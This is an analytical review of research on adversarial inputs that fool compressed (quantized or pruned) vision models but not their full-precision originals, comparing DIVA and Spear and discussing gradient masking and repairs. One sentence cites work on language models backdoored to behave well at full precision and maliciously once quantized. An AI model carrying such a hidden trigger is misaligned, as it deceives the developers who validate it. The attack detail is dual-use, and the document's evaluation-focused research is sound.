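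An input can also fool one model but not another when the two differ only in their random starting weights. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) trained five handwritten-digit classifiers that differed only in this way, and could fool a chosen subset while the others still gave the right label. Another precursor to DIVA, *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020), searches for inputs on which two models disagree, using only their outputs. DIVA's result is more striking than the digit-classifier result because an 8-bit model starts as a copy of its original and most developers expect it to behave the same way.

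### Pruned classifiers

Hao and colleagues also pruned the three networks to a third of their original size, then fine-tuned them. They quantized the pruned networks to make a second set. With DIVA, 98% to 100% of the images fooled the compressed networks but not the originals.

Ordinary PGD came much closer to DIVA on the pruned networks than on the quantized ones. The pruned networks already differed a great deal from their originals on unaltered images. One model was right and the other wrong on 17.1% to 33.5% of these images, and their probabilities for the true label differed by 10 to 36.1 percentage points on average. Hao and colleagues think that pruning changed the weights more drastically than quantization did, so PGD could fool the compressed model without also fooling the original.

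This also limits what we can conclude from the pruning result about lightly pruned networks. A developer can detect disagreement of 17% or more without running an attack, by comparing the two models' answers on ordinary test images. The quantized networks are more worrying because they looked much more like their originals.

### Attackers with less access

DIVA as described needs both models. A buyer who extracts the compressed model from a phone may not have the original, which might exist only on the manufacturer's servers. Hao and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the original, a full-precision network that imitates the compressed model's outputs. They trained it on 12,811 ImageNet images that they had not used to fine-tune or test the models, then ran DIVA on the substitute and the real compressed model. On 71.1% to 96.2% of the images, the attack still fooled the compressed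 model while the real original stayed right.

Where possible, the attacker's substitute started from ImageNet weights that TensorFlow distributes publicly. Hao and colleagues had built the dense models by fine-tuning public weights from the same source, so the substitute and the hidden original were probably similar from the start, which helped the attacker. That similarity is realistic when a company builds on a public model, but the attack might work less well against a network trained from scratch.

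Hao and colleagues also tested an attacker who had neither model and had to build substitutes for both. DIVA then succeeded on 30.3% to 77.2% of the images. They report that this beat PGD, even though PGD had full access to the compressed model. But on the stricter test, which uses the five most likely labels, DIVA succeeded on only 17.6% to 21% of the images, which was worse than PGD.

### A face recogniser on real 8-bit software

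The ImageNet experiments used simulated quantization to obtain gradients. To check whether the failures also appeared in integer arithmetic, Hao and colleagues converted a face recogniser to a real 8-bit TensorFlow Lite model and ran it on an ARM processor, the type found in most phones. The converted model chose among 150 public figures with 99.0% accuracy, compared with 99.4% for the dense version.

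TensorFlow Lite doesn't provide gradients, so the researchers computed the attack on the simulated version and ran the resulting images on the real one. DIVA succeeded on 98% of them. In one example, the 8-bit model identified the actor Nicolas Cage as the comedian Jerry Seinfeld with 95.7% confidence, while the dense model still recognised Cage with 93.4% confidence. The two models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary faces, so a developer comparing only their accuracies would have had little reason to expect such disagreements.

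Controlling which wrong identity the compressed model predicted was harder. Hao and colleagues added a target person to the objective for ten of the people, but could only narrow the mistakes to a set of 8.3 people on average. An attacker who wanted to pass as one particular person would need a better version of the attack.

### Classifiers trained to resist attacks

All these networks were trained in the ordinary way. Robust training, also called adversarial training, trains a network on adversarial examples computed during training. Hao and colleagues took a ResNet50 that Mądry's group had trained this way, quantized it and attacked it with a budget of 8/255.

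Compressed-only failures were much rarer on the defended networks. PGD produced them on 10.5% of the images and DIVA, with c set to 5, on 12.8%. DIVA's lead shrank from more than 40 percentage points on the undefended networks to 2.3. The quantized model's robust accuracy was 22.63% under PGD and 21.77% under DIVA, so the two attacks also fooled it about equally often.

But c mattered more on this network than on the undefended ones. Hao and colleagues found that the best value was 1.5, which gave a success rate "10.1% higher compared to PGD". They probably mean percentage points, which would put DIVA's success rate at about 20.6%, roughly twice PGD's. If they meant 10.1% of PGD's rate, DIVA would have reached only 11.6%, less than the 12.8% it achieved with c = 5, and 1.5 would not be the best value. Robust training therefore probably cut DIVA's success rate from over 90% to about 20%, rather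 than to 12.8%.

Hao and colleagues think that robust training shrinks the region where the two models disagree, which would explain attacks that fool both models instead of one. The perturbation budget may also explain them. Fooling a robust network takes a larger perturbation, so the attacker has less of the budget left for keeping the dense model right.

The network was still not very robust. Its robust accuracy was about 22%, so it failed on nearly four fifths of the images, including any it got wrong without an attack. The experiment also covers only one architecture and one quantization method. It supports the idea that compressed-only failures become rarer as robustness improves, but it doesn't show how rare they would be in a network that resists most attacks.

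Robust training doesn't remove the problem for pruned networks either. *Samples on Thin Ice* (2023) retested three leading methods for pruning a network while preserving its robustness and found that earlier work had overestimated how robust the pruned networks were. These networks typically misclassified the inputs closest to the dense network's decision boundary. A dense model can therefore classify an input correctly by such a small margin that the pruned model gets it wrong.

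### Debugging on the dense model

Failures that occur only in the compressed model are especially hard to diagnose and fix for an operator who debugs on the dense model. Suppose a camera running the compressed model misidentifies a visitor, and the operator runs the image on the dense model. The dense model returns the right name, so the operator may conclude that nobody attacked the camera. Adding the image to the dense model's training data may not help much, because that model already identifies the visitor correctly.

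To find the cause, the operator has to run the image on the version that was on the camera. Some devices may still run old versions, and Hao and colleagues point out that the operator might have to recreate many versions to learn which devices the image fools. An attacker could fool many devices in the meantime.

Keeping a copy of every deployed version would make this easier. A disagreement between the camera and the dense model isn't proof of an attack, though. On 8.1% of ordinary photographs, one of the 8-bit ResNet50 and its original was right and the other was wrong. Confidence may be a better clue. Ordinary disagreements are mostly near ties, while in the pineapple and face examples each model was over 75% confident in a different label. An operator could flag such cases for inspection. This would raise some false alarms, since 8-bit TensorFlow Lite models sometimes disagree with a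 confident original even without an attack. An attacker who knew about the check could aim for less confident mistakes.

Testing only the original model can also let an attacker who supplies the weights hide malicious behavior. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes models designed to behave well at full precision and maliciously once a developer quantizes them, a problem it calls a "validation-deployment gap". DIVA changes only the input, so it requires no control over the weights.

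### Later searches and repairs

Hao and colleagues published their code, including the robust-training experiment, so other researchers can rerun the study. Two later studies looked for the same kind of failure, but they aren't replications, because neither cites DIVA or compares its results with DIVA's. One of them, *Spear* by Yu and colleagues, trains a separate network to generate the attacks.

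In *Detecting and Repairing Deviated Outputs of Compressed Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) use almost the same objective as DIVA with c = 1. The main difference is that they use the dense model's predicted label instead of the true one, so they don't need labelled images. For pruned networks, they also look for units that are active in the dense model but not in the compressed one, and try to widen that difference.

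Li and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 classifiers, each in a version with 75% of its convolutional weights pruned and an 8-bit version. Starting from 5,000 images and changing each ten times, they found between 554 and 2,751 altered images per compressed model on which only the compressed model changed its answer. The pruned ResNet18 had 1,959, though its accuracy was the same as the dense model's, 95.80%. These counts aren't directly comparable with DIVA's success rates, because Li and colleagues counted the image after every change and used different limits on the perturbation. But they show that a second team could find many such failures with much the same objective as DIVA's.

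Li and colleagues then tried to repair the compressed models by fine-tuning each one on a mix of ordinary training data and the altered images, which they labeled with the dense model's answers. The table gives the number of failures before and after the repair, first among the images they had found and then among a separate set they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

| Compressed model | Images found by the search | Separate images |
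|---|---|---|
| Pruned VGG11 | 1,731 → 636 | 829 → 533 |
| Pruned ResNet18 | 1,959 → 617 | 991 → 477 |
| Pruned DenseNet121 | 1,417 → 513 | 617 → 514 |
| 8-bit VGG11 | 767 → 0 | 389 → 236 |
| 8-bit ResNet18 | 554 → 0 | 310 → 219 |
| 8-bit DenseNet121 | 2,751 → 167 | 1,450 → 330 |

The repair worked much better on the images used for fine-tuning than on separate images. When Li and colleagues ran a new search on the repaired models, they found about as many failures as before. Fine-tuning had corrected the compressed model's predictions on particular images without making it behave much more like the dense model in general.

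The repaired models became more accurate under FGSM, the single-step attack. With perturbations of up to 8/255, the pruned ResNet18's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.8%, above the dense model's 41.2%. Li and colleagues didn't test stronger attacks such as PGD, so part of this improvement could be due to gradient masking.

A more direct defence would train the compressed model to stay right wherever the dense model resists an attack. Angioni and colleagues developed a method of this kind for replacing one robust classifier with another. It fine-tunes the new model on adversarial examples, with a constraint that encourages it to succeed where the old model did. This reduced the number of attacks that fooled the new model but not the old one, but they didn't test the method on pruned or quantized models.

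## What did the Spear study add, and how strong is its evidence?

In 2024, Yu and colleagues published the most direct criticism of the transfer test and built an attack called Spear to support it. They also extended the search for compressed-only failures from image classifiers to object detectors. Their results show that Spear can fool compressed classifiers, but they give much less evidence that it does not also fool the dense model. For object detectors, they offer only one example.

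### The argument against the transfer test

The transfer test, which Vora and colleagues ran in their benchmark of pruned networks, covers only attacks designed for the dense model. Yu and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead exploit the zeros or the rounding that compression introduced. The dense model has neither, so it might behave normally on an input that fools the compressed one.

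The Spear study illustrates this with two attacked photographs. A dense classifier labels the first a tench, a kind of fish, while its compressed version labels it a reel. In the second, a dense network correctly outlines the traffic lights, a car and a person crossing the road, while its compressed version labels the person a snowboard. In both cases, the dense and compressed models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images.

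The "snowboard" label is the more worrying mistake, and the researchers warn that such an error could be fatal in a self-driving car. The "reel" label is milder because they say a reel is also plainly visible in the photograph.

### How Spear makes its attacks

PGD and DIVA search for a new perturbation for each image. Yu and colleagues instead train a neural network, the Spear attacker, to alter clean images within the budget. Once trained, it can alter new images without a separate search for each.

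A second network, the Spear detector, estimates how different the clean and altered images look. Its feedback trains the attacker to make changes that are hard to notice. The weights of the dense and compressed models stay fixed throughout.

The attacker's training minimises this combined loss:

L = α₁ · Lp(clean) + α₂ / Lp(attacked) + β₁ · Ld(clean) + β₂ / Ld(attacked) + γ · La

Lp, the prediction loss, is the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions and grows as they move apart. Ld, the distillation loss, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between softened versions of the same predictions and is zero when they are identical. La is the loss from the Spear detector. The five multipliers set how much each term counts.

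Softening means dividing a model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at the usual temperature of 1, and 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at a temperature of 4. The softened probabilities show more clearly how the model ranks the less likely answers. Yu and colleagues borrowed the idea from distillation, but they don't report the temperature they used.

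| Term | Intended purpose |
|---|---|
| α₁ · Lp(clean) | Make the models' predictions agree on clean images |
| α₂ / Lp(attacked) | Make the predictions differ on attacked images |
| β₁ · Ld(clean) | Make the softened predictions agree on clean images |
| β₂ / Ld(attacked) | Make the softened predictions differ on attacked images |
| γ · La | Keep the perturbation hard to notice |

Training minimizes the total, but the attacker wants the two losses for attacked images to be large, so those terms are reciprocals. The reciprocals also have the strongest effect on training where the models still agree. If Ld rises from 0.1 to 0.2, its reciprocal falls from 10 to 5, but a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 lowers the reciprocal by only 0.02.

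The researchers gave the most weight to softened disagreement on attacked images. They set the multipliers α₁, α₂, β₁, β₂ and γ to 1, 1.5, 2, 4 and 1 for classifiers, and to 1, 1.5, 3, 6 and 1.5 for object detectors. The losses compare one prediction per image, but object detectors predict many boxes and labels, and the researchers don't explain how they adapted the losses to them.

### The loss doesn't name the model that should fail

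Yu and colleagues say they want the compressed model to fail while the dense one behaves normally, but neither of their two mathematical formulations of this goal requires that outcome.

The Spear study's general objective combines a low loss for the dense model on the clean image x, a high loss for the compressed model on the attacked image x + δ, and a small perturbation δ. It doesn't include the dense model's loss on x + δ, so an ordinary direct attack on the compressed model would satisfy the objective even if it also fooled the dense model.

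The combined loss does use the dense model's predictions on attacked images, but it rewards any disagreement. Suppose the right answer is "dog" and "cat" is the only alternative:

| | Dense model's probability of "dog" | Compressed model's probability of "dog" | Kullback-Leibler divergence | DIVA's objective (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the compressed model is wrong | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
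| Only the dense model is wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 | −0.8 |

Spear's loss gives the same score to an image that fools only the compressed model as to one that fools only the original, whereas DIVA's objective rewards the first and penalises the second. With more than two classes, Spear's loss also rewards images to which the two models give different wrong labels. Images that fool only the compressed model might still be the most common result if that model is easier to fool, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

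As written, the two loss terms for clean images have no effect on training. They depend only on the clean image and on two models whose weights never change, so they add a constant to the loss that the attacker can't alter.

### Results on image classifiers

Yu and colleagues tested Spear on ResNet-50 and on Swin-V2 Base, a transformer, using ImageNet. They made four compressed versions of each:

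- a sparse version with two zeros in every four weights, trained with distillation
- an INT8 version with 8-bit weights and activations, made by quantization-aware training
- an INT4 version with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, also made by quantization-aware training
- an FP8 version with 8-bit floating-point weights and activations, trained from scratch

The Spear study compared Spear with six other attacks: FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD under L∞ and L2 budgets, Carlini-Wagner, and a newer gradient attack called Jitter. It reports the results in a chart and a written summary. Spear lowered the compressed models' accuracy about as much as the other attacks did, or more, and had only a "trivial influence" on the dense model.

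If that summary is right, Spear found many images that fool only the compressed model. Their share is at least the difference between the two models' accuracies. For example, if the dense model stayed 75% accurate and the compressed one fell to 20%, at least 55% of the images would fool only the compressed model. The researchers don't report how many such images there were.

The FP8 results are weaker evidence about compression than the others because the FP8 network was trained from scratch rather than copied from the dense model, even if the two share an architecture. Khan and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can fool one network without fooling another when the two differ only in their random starting weights. Success against the FP8 version could therefore come from separate training rather than from low precision.

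A second figure shows which parts of an image the network relies on. It compares the quantized network under attack with the dense network on the clean image, so it doesn't show how the dense network responds to the attack or settle whether the dense network is safe. As the attack proceeds, the quantized network's attention moves from the tench to the reel. The dense network labels another photograph "tape player" without an attack, while the quantized network labels it "cash machine" during the attack and "weighing machine" at the end.

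### Which parts of the loss matter?

The only exact accuracies for classifiers come from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method at a time. For each of the five terms, Yu and colleagues trained a separate Spear attacker without that term, with all the multipliers set to 1. They ran these attackers on a ResNet-50 with 90% of its weights pruned and on an 8-bit version quantized after training. The table gives the compressed model's accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

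| Term removed | Pruned, ε = 0.01 | Pruned, ε = 0.1 | 8-bit, ε = 0.01 | 8-bit, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 | 20.3 |
| Prediction loss, clean | 52.3 | 22.5 | 53.0 | 22.1 |
| Distillation loss, clean | 53.0 | 23.0 | 53.4 | 23.4 |
| Prediction loss, attacked | 56.8 | 30.8 | 57.4 | 25.3 |
| Distillation loss, attacked | 57.4 | 31.2 | 58.3 | 26.3 |
| Spear detector's loss | 54.4 | 26.6 | 57.7 | 25.9 |

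The losses on attacked images mattered most. Removing either one raised the compressed model's accuracy by 5 to 11 percentage points. We would expect this, since these are the losses that make the models disagree.

The rows for the clean-image losses are harder to explain. These losses are constants, so removing them shouldn't change the attack, yet accuracy rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points. Either results vary this much between training runs, or the software does something that the paper doesn't describe. Random variation alone would be surprising, because accuracy rose in every comparison. However, all the comparisons for each network share the same complete Spear attacker, so one unusually successful run of that attacker would make every removal seem to weaken the attack.

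The researchers also conclude that the distillation losses matter more than the prediction losses, but the differences are too small to support a ranking. In most cases they are about one point or less, which is smaller than most of the unexplained changes from removing the clean-image terms.

Removing the Spear detector's loss also had a puzzling effect. The loss rewards less noticeable perturbations, so without it the attacker should be able to use more of its budget and do more damage. Instead, the attack became weaker. The detector's feedback may have made training more stable, but the experiment doesn't test this.

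Spear also looks weak as an ordinary attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Spear's ε of 0.1 is more than three times DIVA's budget of 8/255, assuming both use the L∞ norm. Even so, the 8-bit ResNet-50 was still about 20% accurate under Spear, while DIVA fooled a similar network on 97% of the images the network had originally classified correctly. This may be because Spear uses one trained network for all images instead of searching for the best perturbation for each. A developer who treated accuracy under Spear as the compressed model's robust accuracy could therefore overstate it considerably.

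### Results on object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Yu and colleagues tested two detectors, RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Their main measure is box average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on whether the detector finds the objects, places the boxes well and gives the right labels.

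| Detector | PGD, ε = 0.001 | Spear, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Spear, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, dense | 38.25 | not reported | 32.20 | not reported |
| RetinaNet, 90% pruned | 37.27 | 35.71 | 31.35 | 30.41 |
| RetinaNet, 50% pruned | 37.86 | 35.15 | 33.10 | 31.86 |
| RetinaNet, INT8 | 38.34 | 36.21 | 33.67 | 32.46 |
| Mask R-CNN, dense | 41.92 | not reported | 35.15 | not reported |
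| Mask R-CNN, 90% pruned | 41.31 | 38.65 | 34.69 | 32.28 |
| Mask R-CNN, 50% pruned | 41.98 | 38.21 | 35.18 | 31.98 |
| Mask R-CNN, INT8 | 42.05 | 39.54 | 35.57 | 33.06 |

Spear reduced AP by 0.9 to 3.8 points more than PGD did on every compressed detector. It also did more damage than FGSM and DeepFool, which were weaker than PGD in nearly every case. The researchers report that AP varied by no more than 0.15 points with different random seeds, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

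However, the Spear study doesn't report how the dense detectors performed on Spear's examples. If Spear's examples for the half-pruned Mask R-CNN also reduced the dense version's score from 41.92 to about 38, Spear would be a somewhat stronger general attack, and its lead over PGD would not be evidence about compression. If the dense version stayed near 42, that lead would support the criticism of the transfer test. Running the dense detectors on the finished examples would have distinguished the two cases with little extra work.

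AP also doesn't show what kind of mistake a detector makes. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) found that PGD could make one detector lose nearly all its boxes while another kept more than 70% of them, though most of those were wrong. The second detector was a spiking neural network, which computes with brief pulses, so compressed versions of ordinary detectors may not behave this way. But the snowboard example raises the same concern, because counting detections alone wouldn't reveal that a person had been given the wrong label.

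### The PGD results are too weak

PGD did surprisingly little damage in these experiments. Yu and colleagues give no AP for clean images, but Detectron2, the software library they cite, lists 38.7 for a fully trained RetinaNet with the same ResNet-50 backbone. If they used that version, PGD with ε = 0.1 removed 17% of its AP. AdelaiDet's *MODEL ZOO*, another list of trained detectors, gives 42.9 for a Mask R-CNN with the same ResNet-101 backbone, which would put the Mask R-CNN's loss at 18%.

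Other researchers found that undefended detectors fail almost completely under smaller budgets:

- Kang and Baek removed 95.9% of the mean AP of YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector, with ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255.
- *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) reports a fall from 33.51% to 0.02% for a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone, on 500 COCO images with a budget of 16/255.
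- *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) found that ordinary detectors fell to nearly zero on another set of photographs, PASCAL VOC, with ε = 8.

An ε of 0.1 is about 25/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) uses this 0-to-1 scale and calls 0.1 a fairly large budget for attacking detectors.

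Yu and colleagues may have measured pixels differently, but no obvious choice of scale makes both halves of the table plausible. On a scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 0.1 would be only 0.04% of the range, which could explain why PGD did so little. But the smaller budget of 0.001 would then be 0.0004% of the range, and it is hard to believe that Spear could lower Mask R-CNN's AP by several points with such a tiny change. An L2 budget would have the same problem.

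The results at ε = 0.001 also suggest a problem with the PGD attack. For such a small change, a network's loss is nearly linear, so following the sign of the gradient is nearly the best possible L∞ attack. PGD should therefore have done about as well as Spear, at least on the pruned 32-bit detectors, whose gradients don't suffer from rounding. Yet the 90%-pruned Mask R-CNN had an AP of 41.31 under PGD and 38.65 under Spear. AP isn't the loss that PGD increases, so the two attacks needn't match exactly, but a poorly chosen loss is one possible reason for the gap.

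Choosing that loss is harder for a detector than for a classifier. Cilloni and colleagues found that RetinaNet produces about 8 million outputs for an image, and in their example 99.98% of these were at or below 0.05. Trying to change all of them can waste effort on boxes that the detector would discard anyway. They also warn that gradients from different outputs can cancel. Kang and Baek made YOLOv3-tiny fail just by minimising its total confidence across all its possible boxes.

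The problem is difficult to diagnose because the researchers leave out some attack settings. They give ε for the detection experiments, but not the norm, pixel scale or number of PGD steps. They also don't explain how they applied a fixed ε to DeepFool, a minimum-distance attack. By contrast, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes 61 object detectors, states the norm, budget and number of steps in the name of its robustness measure.

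### Which model did the baseline attacks use?

Yu and colleagues don't say whether they computed the PGD examples for a compressed detector on that detector or on its dense original. They call the other attacks "white-box", which usually means that the attacker has the target's weights. But they also describe Spear as a white-box attack with access to the original model, so the term doesn't show which model they used for PGD.

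The meaning of Spear's lead over PGD depends on which model PGD attacked. If PGD attacked each compressed model directly, the lead would show that Spear is stronger than a direct attack. If the PGD examples came from the dense model, Spear had the advantage of using the compressed model during training, and a well-run direct attack might have done just as well.

The scores aren't enough to tell whether the examples came from the dense model. Raising PGD's ε from 0.001 to 0.1 lowered the dense RetinaNet's score by 6.1 points and the INT8 version's by 4.7. A smaller drop for the compressed model would make sense if the examples came from the dense one. But the scores of the dense and half-pruned versions of Mask R-CNN both fell by 6.8 points, which could happen either way.

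Even the dense detectors may not have faced a direct attack. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner*, PGD examples made on one detector lowered the mean AP of a different one from 53.74% to 45.03%, a loss of 16%. The dense detectors in the Spear study seem to have lost a similar 17% and 18%, whereas direct attacks usually cause near-total failure. This is only a resemblance, and badly chosen PGD settings could produce the same numbers.

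### Spear compared with DIVA

DIVA gives stronger evidence than Spear that some attacks fool only the compressed model. Its objective specifies which model should fail, it counts an attack as successful only if the original model stays correct, and it compares its attack with PGD run directly on the compressed model at a stated budget. Spear does none of these things clearly, although its experiments came two years later. Spear extends the tests to object detectors, a transformer, and 4-bit and FP8 networks. Its trained attacker could also take less computation for a developer with many images to test, because DIVA needs a new search for each image. But the developer would probably have to train a new attacker for every compressed version.

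### Has anyone repeated the study?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published Spear's code or an independent replication. Yu and colleagues link to the software they used for pruning, quantization and the original networks, but not to Spear. Without the code, other researchers can't easily check the pixel scale, the source of the PGD examples or the effect of the clean-image terms.

Yu and colleagues also mention early results in which training on Spear's examples made compressed models more robust, but they give no figures and leave the defence to later work.

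Two later studies, *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) and *Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026), attack vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacked models save computation by discarding or merging parts of an image. Both studies also report how the uncompressed model performs on the same attacked images, a comparison missing from the Spear detection table.

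## What goes wrong when the compressed model is attacked directly?

A direct attack avoids the main weakness of the transfer test, but gradient masking can make a quantized model look more robust than it is. In one network with binary weights and activations, the measured robust accuracy ranged from 78% to 0.01%, depending on the attack.

### Why the gradient can fail

Suppose a network rounds an activation to multiples of 0.1 and then multiplies it by 3. If the activation rises from 0.52 to 0.54, the output stays at 1.5. The output changes only where the rounded value changes, such as at 0.55, where it jumps from 1.5 to 1.8. The exact slope is zero everywhere else, so an attacker who computes it can't tell which way to push the activation. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this makes heavily quantized networks look more secure than they are.

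Integer software often can't compute gradients. If the attack program stops with an error, the tester knows something is wrong. But if it treats the missing gradient as zero, it may return the image almost unchanged, which the tester would count as a failed attack.

Gradients can also vanish when a network's raw scores are very large. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the usual loss has this slope for each score:

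p − y

where p is the probability of that label and y is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. With two labels and a lead of 5 for the right one, the wrong label has a probability of 0.0067. If the scores are four times larger, the lead is 20 and the probability is about 0.000000002. A 32-bit number can't represent the right label's probability that precisely, so the computer stores it as exactly 1, and that label's part of the gradient is exactly zero.

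FGSM and PGD with an L∞ budget use only the sign of the gradient, so they can still use a tiny gradient but not a gradient of zero. Binary networks are especially prone to zero gradients because their weights of −1 and 1 are much larger than typical full-precision weights and can produce very large scores. Zero gradients can also occur without quantization. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in ordinary ballot-image classifiers, which often assigned a probability of 1 to their answers.

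### Simulating the quantized model

A developer who has the compressed model's weights and settings can usually get a gradient as follows:

1. Simulate the deployed model in floating point, with the same weights and rounding grids, and use the straight-through estimator for the gradients.
2. Run PGD on the simulation from several random starting points.
3. Run the finished images on the real integer model, and count only the mistakes it makes.

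The straight-through estimator ignores the rounding when it computes the slope, so it gives a slope of 3 in the example above. An attacker who wants a larger output raises the activation, perhaps from 0.52 to 0.54. This step doesn't change the output, but the next one raises the activation to 0.56 and the output jumps to 1.8. An attacker using the exact gradient would not have taken the first step.

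The estimator is only an approximation. It gives a slope of zero for values outside the grid's range, so clipped activations can still block the gradient.

The last step shows whether the simulation matches the deployed model. In one such check, Rehman and Shafique measured 27.58% accuracy under PGD on their simulated 8-bit EEGNet and 27.78% on the native version. A large difference would mean the attack had exploited the simulation, or that the two versions used different settings.

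### Rescaling the scores

Simulation doesn't solve the problem of very large scores. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, multiply all the scores by a positive number β before the softmax. This keeps them in the same order, so the network's answers don't change. The gradient with respect to the image becomes

(p(β) − y) · β · J

where p(β) contains the new probabilities and J, the Jacobian, records how each score responds to each input value. If the right label leads by 20, setting β to 0.1 reduces the lead to 2 and raises the wrong label's probability to 0.12, which is large enough to give a useful gradient. But β can't be too small, because it also multiplies J.

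Gupta and Ajanthan choose β in two ways. The first method measures how strongly the network magnifies small changes to its input, sets β to the inverse, and then checks that the right label's probability isn't too close to 1. The average magnification was about 35 in a ResNet-18 with binary weights, compared with 8 in the full-precision version. The second method tries 100 values of β for each image and keeps the one that makes the gradient most sensitive to changes in the image.

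They tested binary networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies, in percent, of networks with binary weights only and with binary weights and activations:

| Attack | VGG-16, weights | VGG-16, both | ResNet-18, weights | ResNet-18, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 47.3 | 78.0 | 27.0 | 8.6 |
| PGD, 20 starts | 38.5 | 59.3 | 17.9 | 1.9 |
| Square Attack | 2.0 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 21.5 |
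| Auto-PGD | 8.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| PGD with rescaled scores | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last row uses the first method for choosing β. The full-precision versions' accuracy fell to 0% or nearly 0% under ordinary PGD with one start. A developer who ran only that attack would have concluded that binarizing VGG-16 protected it against most attacks, when it provided almost no protection.

Using more starting points helped, but even with 20, three of the four networks still looked far more robust than they were. Every start uses the same faulty gradient, so restarts work best when the gradient fails only at some points. Auto-PGD did better on most of the networks, partly because its loss used differences between raw scores, which avoids the softmax.

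The Square Attack, which needs no gradient, showed that the networks with binary weights were less robust than they had seemed. But on the ResNet-18 whose activations were also binary, it did less damage than ordinary PGD. Costa and Pinto's 8-bit network also mostly resisted the Square Attack, although other attacks fooled it easily. A gradient-free attack is therefore a useful additional check, but its failure doesn't show that a model is robust.

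Gradient-free and other iterative attacks may also succeed only with larger perturbations. *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* reports this for quantized networks and interprets it as a sign of resistance. That may be right, but an attack that searches poorly would also find perturbations larger than necessary.

Choosing β badly can weaken an attack. On a full-precision network trained to resist attacks, accuracy was 48.7% under ordinary PGD, 61.3% with β fixed at 0.1, and 47.2% with the first of Gupta and Ajanthan's methods. Running the rescaled attack alongside the ordinary one is therefore safer.

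It's unclear how far these results apply beyond fully binary networks. Gupta and Ajanthan expect their method to help with networks that use several bits, but they didn't test any. They found no gradient masking in binary ImageNet networks that kept their first and last layers in floating point. Rehman and Shafique found no serious masking in simulated 8-bit networks either.

### Transferred attacks as a cross-check

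An attacker who has the compressed model can use any perturbation, including one computed on another model. A good direct attack should therefore do at least as much damage as a transferred one with the same budget. If the transferred attack clearly does more damage, the direct attack is failing to find effective perturbations that exist within that budget.

Gupta and Ajanthan attacked their binary ResNet-18 with PGD examples made on a full-precision network with the same architecture. These did more damage than PGD examples made on the binary network itself. Another common check, whether more steps make the attack stronger, also revealed a problem. Increasing the perturbation budget did not reveal one, so a tester who used only that check would have missed the gradient masking.

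*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017), an early study of binary networks, shows the same warning sign. The researchers trained classifiers on handwritten digits. Some had binary weights and activations in their hidden layers, and others also had a learned factor that shrank the activations. For the transferred attacks, they trained a small substitute for each network, starting with 150 images and using that network's predictions as labels. The table gives accuracies under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Each range covers networks of three sizes.

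| Network | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17–22% | 73–79% |
| Binary | 59–78% | 39–55% |
| Binary with learned scaling | 11–16% | 51–56% |

For the plain binary networks, an attack transferred from a crude substitute model was stronger than a direct attack. The largest network was 78% accurate under the direct attack but only 39% accurate under the transferred one. For the other two kinds of network, the direct attack was much stronger, as expected.

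The scaling factor removed the binary networks' apparent advantage under direct attack. Galloway and colleagues measured raw scores about four times larger in a plain binary network than in scaled or full-precision networks, and recognised that the larger scores masked the gradient. The comparison supports that explanation, although scaling also changed how the networks trained.

They were more optimistic about a network that picked some of its binary weights at random each time it ran. An iterative attack then faces a slightly different network at every step. The smallest random network was 71% accurate after 100 steps of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which reduced nearly all the full-precision networks to 0% accuracy. After 1,000 steps, it was 38% accurate. *ARBiBench* (2023) reports that later work showed this kind of robustness to be fake. An attacker can average the gradient over many random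 versions of the network to find a direction that works on most of them.

Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, computed one universal perturbation for each network and added it to every test image. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations made on 2-, 3- and 4-bit versions of ResNet-18 fooled those versions on about 54% to 63% of images. Perturbations transferred from the full-precision network and from networks pruned after training fooled them on at least 67%. The quantized networks had looked more robust under direct attack, but at least part of that advantage came from the weakness of the attack.

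On SVHN, the same researchers found little difference between the quantized and full-precision networks under direct attack. Quantizing a network to a few bits therefore doesn't always mask its gradient, so a developer has to check for masking with each model and dataset.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* makes the stronger claim that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantized targets than dense ones. The opposite was true in most of the experiments on image classifiers. The cross-check doesn't depend on that claim, because it compares two attacks on the same quantized model.

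### Two studies with opposite conclusions

*Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* tested five ResNets on Office-31, a collection of photographs of office objects. The researchers rounded the networks to 8 bits after training and attacked each version directly. The table gives the resulting accuracies in percent. Salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels black or white and needs no gradient.

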